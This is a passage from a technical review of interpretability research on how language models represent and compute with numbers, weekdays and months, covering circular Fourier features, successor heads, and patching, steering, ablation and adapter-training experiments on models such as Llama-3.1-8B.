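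They also altered the training text, in one version replacing every number with a random one drawn according to how often each number occurs. The transformer's embeddings still showed periods 2, 5 and 10, but probes for remainders fell to chance. Limiting each training sequence to two numbers also weakened the probes for periods 5 and 10, while a limit of eight did little harm. The model evidently learns to represent last digits in a usable form partly from text where several numbers appear together. Numbered lists and tables are examples of such text, though Fu and colleagues did not test them separately.

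In existing models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, probes have recovered remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. A model with a successor head therefore probably has clean last-digit information in its embeddings, whether or not the head uses it.

### Circles for weekdays and months

Engels and colleagues grouped autoencoder features that pointed in similar directions and plotted what each group represented. In GPT-2 Small, one group placed the weekdays in order around a circle, another the months, and a third the years of the twentieth century. When they ranked 1,000 groups using statistical tests for shapes that don't split into simpler features, these three came 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively. Weekday and month circles also appeared in Mistral 7B.

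They then asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10, no better than guessing, so a model can have a clear circle without being able to use it to do this arithmetic.

To test whether the larger models use the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the starting day or month to another position on it and replaced the rest of the vector with its average over all the questions, leaving almost nothing except the new position. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as copying the whole vector from a question that started with the new day or month.

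On weekday questions, the probe's plane at layer 8 of Mistral put the logit of the new answer 2.58 above that of the old one. The plane suggested by the autoencoder groups gave a lead of 2.01 there, but it worked better than the probe's in nearby layers. Two layers earlier, it gave a lead of 2.32, while the probe fitted at layer 8 had no effect. Engels and colleagues also tried positions off the circle, and Mistral's answer depended on the angle. "Very early on Monday" fell on the Sunday side of Monday, and "very late on Monday" on the Tuesday side.

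These tests show that models read a starting day from its circle, but they don't show which component does this or how the model reaches the answer. For example, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B computes month sums in base ten.

The weekday circle would let a successor head step from Sunday back to Monday with a seventh of a turn. On the circle with period 10, a step from Sunday, the seventh day, would lead to eight, which doesn't correspond to a weekday. One matrix could rotate the weekday circle by 51.4°, the month circle by 30° and the period-10 circle by 36°, as long as the circles lie in different planes.

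The head would then be doing several similar operations side by side, rather than one more general "next" operation. This is consistent with two results: the mod-10 features failed to steer weekdays, and the mod-7 probe failed to carry over to them. The Roman numeral result fits less well, since a position did transfer from "II" to "Tuesday".

### Where the circles come from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circles to the training text. They start with word embedding models such as word2vec, which have no attention heads and learn one vector per word from how often words occur near each other. Earlier work had shown that the main directions of these vectors match the main patterns in a table of word co-occurrences adjusted for how common each word is.

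In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mostly on the gap between them. March and April behave like August and September. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves the table unchanged, and the main patterns of any table with this property are sine and cosine waves around the cycle. The wave that completes one cycle a year gives the circle. Waves with two, three or more cycles add ripples, and Karkada and colleagues derived their sizes. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with the gap, the wave with n cycles has an amplitude of about

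√(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the plain circle dominates. The predicted shapes closely matched those in word embeddings and in a large language model.

The circle survived even when every sentence containing two months was deleted. Many other words vary with the season, so a month's place in the year can still be recovered from its links to words like "snow". The accompanying mathematical account attributes the effect to the combined influence of such words.

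This makes circles weaker evidence about what a model computes, because they appear in systems that compute nothing with them. It also suggests why succession could be easy to learn. If every month appears in text in the same way, the same rotation leads from each month to the next, and a head needs to learn only that one. The direction of the rotation has to come from word order, because co-occurrence in this theory is symmetrical, so February and April are equally close to March.

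For sequences with two ends, such as years, the theory instead predicts a rippled curve in which each wave appears as either a sine or a cosine but not both. A rotation needs both, so a head could only approximate the step by combining waves of different lengths. The alphabet also has two ends, so the theory gives no reason to expect the step through it to be as exact as the step through the months.

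### One geometry or several

Two studies from 2026 looked for a geometry shared by different kinds of order, and both found that the geometry varies between them. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) examined digits, months and size words from "tiny" to "gigantic" in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and measured the correlation between each item's rank and its position along one main direction. The correlation was about 0.81 for digits, even though 0 lay far from the other nine. It was only 0.41 for months, as it should be for a cycle, because a line can't put December next to January.

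Singh also trained a probe on each set to predict rank. The probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.2 at every layer. He concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order. This seems to conflict with the last-digit probe in Pythia-1.4B, which worked on sequences that were not in its training data.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks. Singh fitted each direction to about a dozen items or fewer in a space with more than a thousand dimensions. Many directions would fit so few points equally well, so two probes could differ even if the model used a common axis. A straight line would also miss last digits that lie on a circle. Training a probe on one set and testing it on another, as Gould, Ong and colleagues did, would be a fairer check. The studies also used different models, and Singh did not edit any vectors to see whether the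 directions affect the output.

In all three models that *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* examines, one direction accounted for more than 90 per cent of the variation between average vectors for bracket depth and for table column. Indentation needed two or three directions. The number of digits in a number needed four or five, with no clear progression from small to large, although a probe could partly recover the digit count.

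The researchers also ranked attention heads by how much each one rearranged the distances between values in the vectors it uses to direct attention. No model had a head in the top 20 for all four tasks. This is evidence against a single head that handles every kind of order, but the ranking covered only how heads direct attention, not their OV matrices. A head could therefore apply the same rotation to several sequences and still rank low.

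## Causal tests on month, weekday and hour arithmetic

In May 2026, Feucht and colleagues tested how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" They found that it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It could instead have rotated August halfway round a circle of months to reach February. Rotation was a reasonable guess, because many models place the months on a circle, and small transformers trained only on modular addition (clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 makes 2) compute with circular features.

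### Counting from January

The questions covered months, weekdays and 24-hour clock times. Each had an input, such as August, and an offset, such as six. Offsets ran from one to twice the cycle length, which gave 288 month questions, 98 weekday questions and 1,152 hour questions. When the offset was no longer than one cycle, the model answered 82 per cent of the month questions correctly, 92 per cent of the weekday questions and 97 per cent of the hour questions. For comparison, the researchers also tested it on plain sums of two numbers up to 100, and it got 97 per cent right.

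With January counted as 1, the model was always right when the month's number plus the offset was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent accurate when the sum was more than 12. Accuracy dropped similarly for hours, from 100 to 61 per cent, and for weekdays, from 95 to 65 per cent.

Adding four months is the same rotation on a circle whether the start is January or November, so a model that rotated should find both equally easy. The drop in accuracy suggests that the model counts from a fixed start. Questions with large totals also tend to have large offsets, which could themselves make the questions harder, but even when the offset was within one cycle, most errors came from questions that ran past the end.

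### Finding the parts of a vector that hold the month and the offset

Feucht and colleagues wanted to patch only the part of a vector that holds, say, the input month. To find that part, they used distributed alignment search, which locates it by training.

The search learns a matrix R whose columns are perpendicular directions of length 1. Together the columns span a small subspace of the residual stream, with at most 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and sums, out of 4,096. If h_o is the vector from the original prompt and h_c is the vector from another prompt, the edited vector is

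h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

This replaces the original vector's component in the subspace and leaves the rest unchanged. Training adjusts R, with the model's weights frozen, to make the edited model give the answer the swap should produce.

Suppose the original question asks for one month after July, and the other asks for three months after January. Swapping only the input month should give February, one month after January. Swapping only the offset should give October, three months after July. Swapping the output should give April, the answer to the other question. Interchange accuracy is the share of test pairs on which the edited model gives the predicted answer.

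The researchers ran the search separately for each task and each quantity at the last token of the prompt. The best results at layer 18 (the nineteenth of 32 layers) were:

| Task | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Output, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

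Just before the layer's MLP, the month and the offset are in separate subspaces that the researchers could edit one at a time. Just after it, accuracy for the input month drops by about 80 points and the researchers could edit the output, so this MLP combines the month and the offset. In plain sums, the two numbers were harder to separate before the MLP, perhaps because earlier layers had already partly merged them.

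High scores from a trained search call for some caution. Each task's 4,096 pairs came only from questions the model answers correctly, about 70 questions for weekdays. The 512 test pairs therefore mostly recombined questions the search had already seen.

A second check used probes to look for the circle directly. At the position of the input word, the probes could recover a circle of months or weekdays through most of the model. At the last token, where the model combines its inputs, they could not reliably recover a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. That is several layers after the combining step, so the model is unlikely to compute with this circle.

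The weekday circle at the input word may also be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved Llama-3.1-8B's vector around the circle at constant speed in layer 2. The model's later response barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as if there were seven separate states. Adding a clock time to the sentence turned the vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", turned the vector about as much as clock times did.

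This weakens the earlier evidence from Engels and colleagues that positions between the days carry meaning. It fits a model that identifies the day and then works with a number, but it isn't evidence against rotation by whole days, which would need only the seven points.

### August becomes 8, and 14 becomes February

The strongest evidence comes from mixing tasks, because the search had never trained on mixed pairs. Feucht and colleagues ran the model on "6+8=" and copied its layer 18 vector into a month question, but only within the subspaces for the two tasks' outputs. If the model represents month totals as ordinary numbers, the copied total of 14 should make it answer February, whatever the question was. Patches like this produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in each of the three calendar tasks. For months, this rate was about the same as the unedited model's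 accuracy on questions with the same totals.

When they also patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, the model answered 14. Across the month questions, it gave the predicted total more than 60 per cent of the time, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. The patch never raised the probability of a month name. The researchers suggest the extra hundred appears because calendar totals are always small, so the model doesn't need to specify a hundreds digit.

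Two questions about months can both have the answer March even though one adds up to 3 and the other to 15. When the researchers patched the layer 18 vectors from such questions into a sum, the model answered with different numbers. The vectors therefore differ between totals of 3 and 15, which would share one position on a circle of twelve.

The model fails on questions like "Twenty months after October", where the total is 30. But for month questions it answered wrongly, the same patch into a sum produced the correct total 63 per cent of the time. In many of these cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. The study did not analyse the later layers, so how the model makes this conversion is unknown.

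Months give the clearest evidence, and the weekday results are less tidy. When the researchers copied a weekday total into a sum, the answer was consistently four too high, as though Monday were 5 instead of 1. In the steering experiment, they got the most consistent results by counting Saturday as 0. If Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, so the two numberings give the same last digit for every total from 10 to 16. That would make sense if the model mostly tracks last digits for weekdays, but the researchers call this part messy and don't claim to understand how the model numbers the days. The evidence from hours has a different weakness, because "18:00" already contains a numeral and the model doesn't have to convert it.

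### Steering with probes trained on sums

If the total is an ordinary number, it should have the base-ten Fourier features that models use for numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to predict the sine and cosine of the total for each period up to 150. The probes clearly recovered periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes also found circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 in month, weekday and hour questions, without training on calendar questions.

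To test whether the model uses these circles, the researchers edited them. "Four months after March" has a total of 7. To steer the model to 6, they moved the point on each circle to the angle for 6, which should make the model answer June instead of July. They edited the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, and also those with periods 20 and 50 for months and hours. Averaged over all questions, the edits shifted probability to the intended answer for each target. Results varied a lot between individual questions, and steering worked for most targets on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January".

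These results needed a strength factor of 10, meaning the edit set each point's angle and also moved it to ten times its original distance from the centre of its circle. If the later layers got the total only from these circles, changing the angle at the normal distance should have been enough. The need for a larger edit suggests that the total is also available elsewhere, either in other directions at layer 18 or through later computation. An edit this large can also push a vector outside the range the model normally produces. The experiment therefore shows that later layers respond to these directions in the right way, but it gives little evidence of how much they depend on them in normal use.

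### Twenty-eight neurons

Each neuron in layer 18's gated MLP takes two weighted sums of the incoming vector, passes one through a smooth threshold function, multiplies the two, and adds the product to the residual stream along a fixed direction. The researchers measured how much of each neuron's output direction lay inside the subspace for the answer to a plain sum. Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer, scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. The same measure identified 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of the hours neurons were among the 28.

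They then set neurons to zero. The table gives accuracy for offsets within one cycle and for plain sums up to 100 + 100. The intact model's scores for hours and sums differ slightly from those reported above because they come from a separate run.

| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | Only the 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
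| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

Removing these 28 neurons did much more harm than removing the other 99.8 per cent of the layer's neurons. This comparison is a better control than most ablations of successor heads have had. The 28 neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions. But the model stayed well above chance without them, so other components must contribute to the arithmetic. The set of 28 probably omits some neurons with long periods, because keeping only these neurons mainly hurt sums of two large numbers.

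Each neuron's activation is periodic in the total, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and the neuron writes to the Fourier plane with the same period. The outputs of neurons that share a period add up to a vector pointing to the total's position on the circle in that plane. Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even. Removing only those two shifted probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the wrong parity.

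Gating also lets these neurons do the multiplication that the Clock algorithm requires. About 17 of the 28 do so fairly directly on calendar questions; one weighted sum depends mainly on the input and the other mainly on the offset. In one neuron, for example, the first sum responds when the hour is a multiple of five and the second when the offset is 1, 6, 11 and so on. *A geometric calculator*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, describes the result as an "addition module" used for sums, weekdays and months.

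### Training the circles instead of the answers

If Llama-3.1-8B does month arithmetic with base-ten circles, making the circles cleaner should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, using month questions with totals up to 96. They added a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of trainable weights, to one early MLP and froze the rest of the model.

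The researchers computed the training loss from the model's layer 18 representations of the input month and the offset, each on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20, without using the model's answers. For each circle, one term of the loss pulled the average position of every value towards its ideal place, and a second term controlled how widely individual prompts scattered around those averages. For comparison, the researchers trained another adapter in the usual way, on the correct month. They trained both adapters only on questions with totals up to 24.

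| Model | All totals (2–96) | 2–24 | 25–48 | 49–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.3% | 79.0% | 22.9% | 27.4% |
| Trained on answers | 71.9% | 100.0% | 78.0% | 58.6% |
| Trained on circles | 73.3% | 96.8% | 66.9% | 67.9% |

The last two rows show results from the best settings found for each method, so they overstate how well both perform. When the researchers chose the settings by performance on totals of 25 to 36 alone, both methods scored 62.8 per cent overall. This suggests that training on the circles worked about as well as training on the answers.

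The choice of circles affected accuracy. Training on random planes left accuracy at 28.4 per cent, below the original model, and assigning values to the wrong places on the right circles cut it to 10.2 per cent. Placing the values evenly along a line gave 60.5 per cent. Training only the period-2 circles, which encode only whether a number is odd or even, gave about 63 per cent. Parity alone can't identify a month, so the training must have improved more than the features it targeted.

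A patching test supports the same conclusion. Todd and colleagues copied the sharpened circles from the trained models into the original one, and accuracy rose only from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent. Copying the 16 directions in which the original and trained models differed most raised it to 68.9 per cent for the model trained on circles and 65.5 per cent for the one trained on answers. Replacing each question's values in those directions with the average across questions with the same total kept most of the gain, so the directions mainly encode the total. Sharpening the circles for the month and the offset had produced a clearer total elsewhere in the vector. This fits the steering result, in which the Fourier features had to be ten times their normal size to control the answer.

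The adapter results also complicate the explanation that the model gets large totals wrong because it usually adds correctly but then fails to convert the total into a month. In that case, the fix should belong in the layers after 18. But when the researchers trained an adapter in a single layer on answers, adapters in layer 14 or earlier fixed almost all the questions with totals of 25 to 36, and those in later layers hardly helped. Todd and colleagues found this surprising. The original model may represent the total clearly enough for a patch to bring out but too weakly for the later layers to convert reliably. Making the total clearer would then fix the answer without any change to the conversion.

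### One month after August

Both this work and the work on successor heads find base-ten structure in how models represent months. In Pythia-1.4B, editing features learned mostly from numerals changed the successor head's output to another month in about half of the edits, while the mod-7 probe failed on weekdays. In Llama-3.1-8B, circles learned from plain sums steer answers about months and weekdays. A model that stores August partly as 8 could use that both to find the next month and to do month arithmetic.

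The two findings still concern different operations. A question about six months after August contains the offset as a word, and the model has to bring that word and the month together before an MLP can combine them. A successor head instead takes a step of one that is fixed in its weights. Feucht and colleagues did not look for successor heads, and they cite *Successor Heads* only among earlier work on the periods in number representations. Their results also come from one model, and nobody seems to have identified successor heads in it.

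Their offsets start at one, so the questions included "What month is one month after August?" Neither they nor Todd and colleagues report a separate result for offsets of one, so it is unknown whether the 28 neurons handle a single step or a head does it more directly. A list such as "June, July, August" is another case, because it contains no offset.

Head 9.1 in GPT-2 Small is one hint that the routes could be similar. After "February", it sometimes favors "third", so something else has to turn that position into a month, much as Llama-3.1-8B produces 14 before it produces February. But the successor head in Pythia-1.4B doesn't need this intermediate step.

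Existing tools allow a direct test. Researchers could run Llama-3.1-8B on "June, July, August", copy the layer 18 vector at the last token into a run on a plain sum, and see whether the model answers 9. They could also remove the 28 neurons and compare how much worse the model gets at continuing the list and at answering "one month after August". If it could still continue the list but not answer the question, it would have separate routes for stepping and adding.
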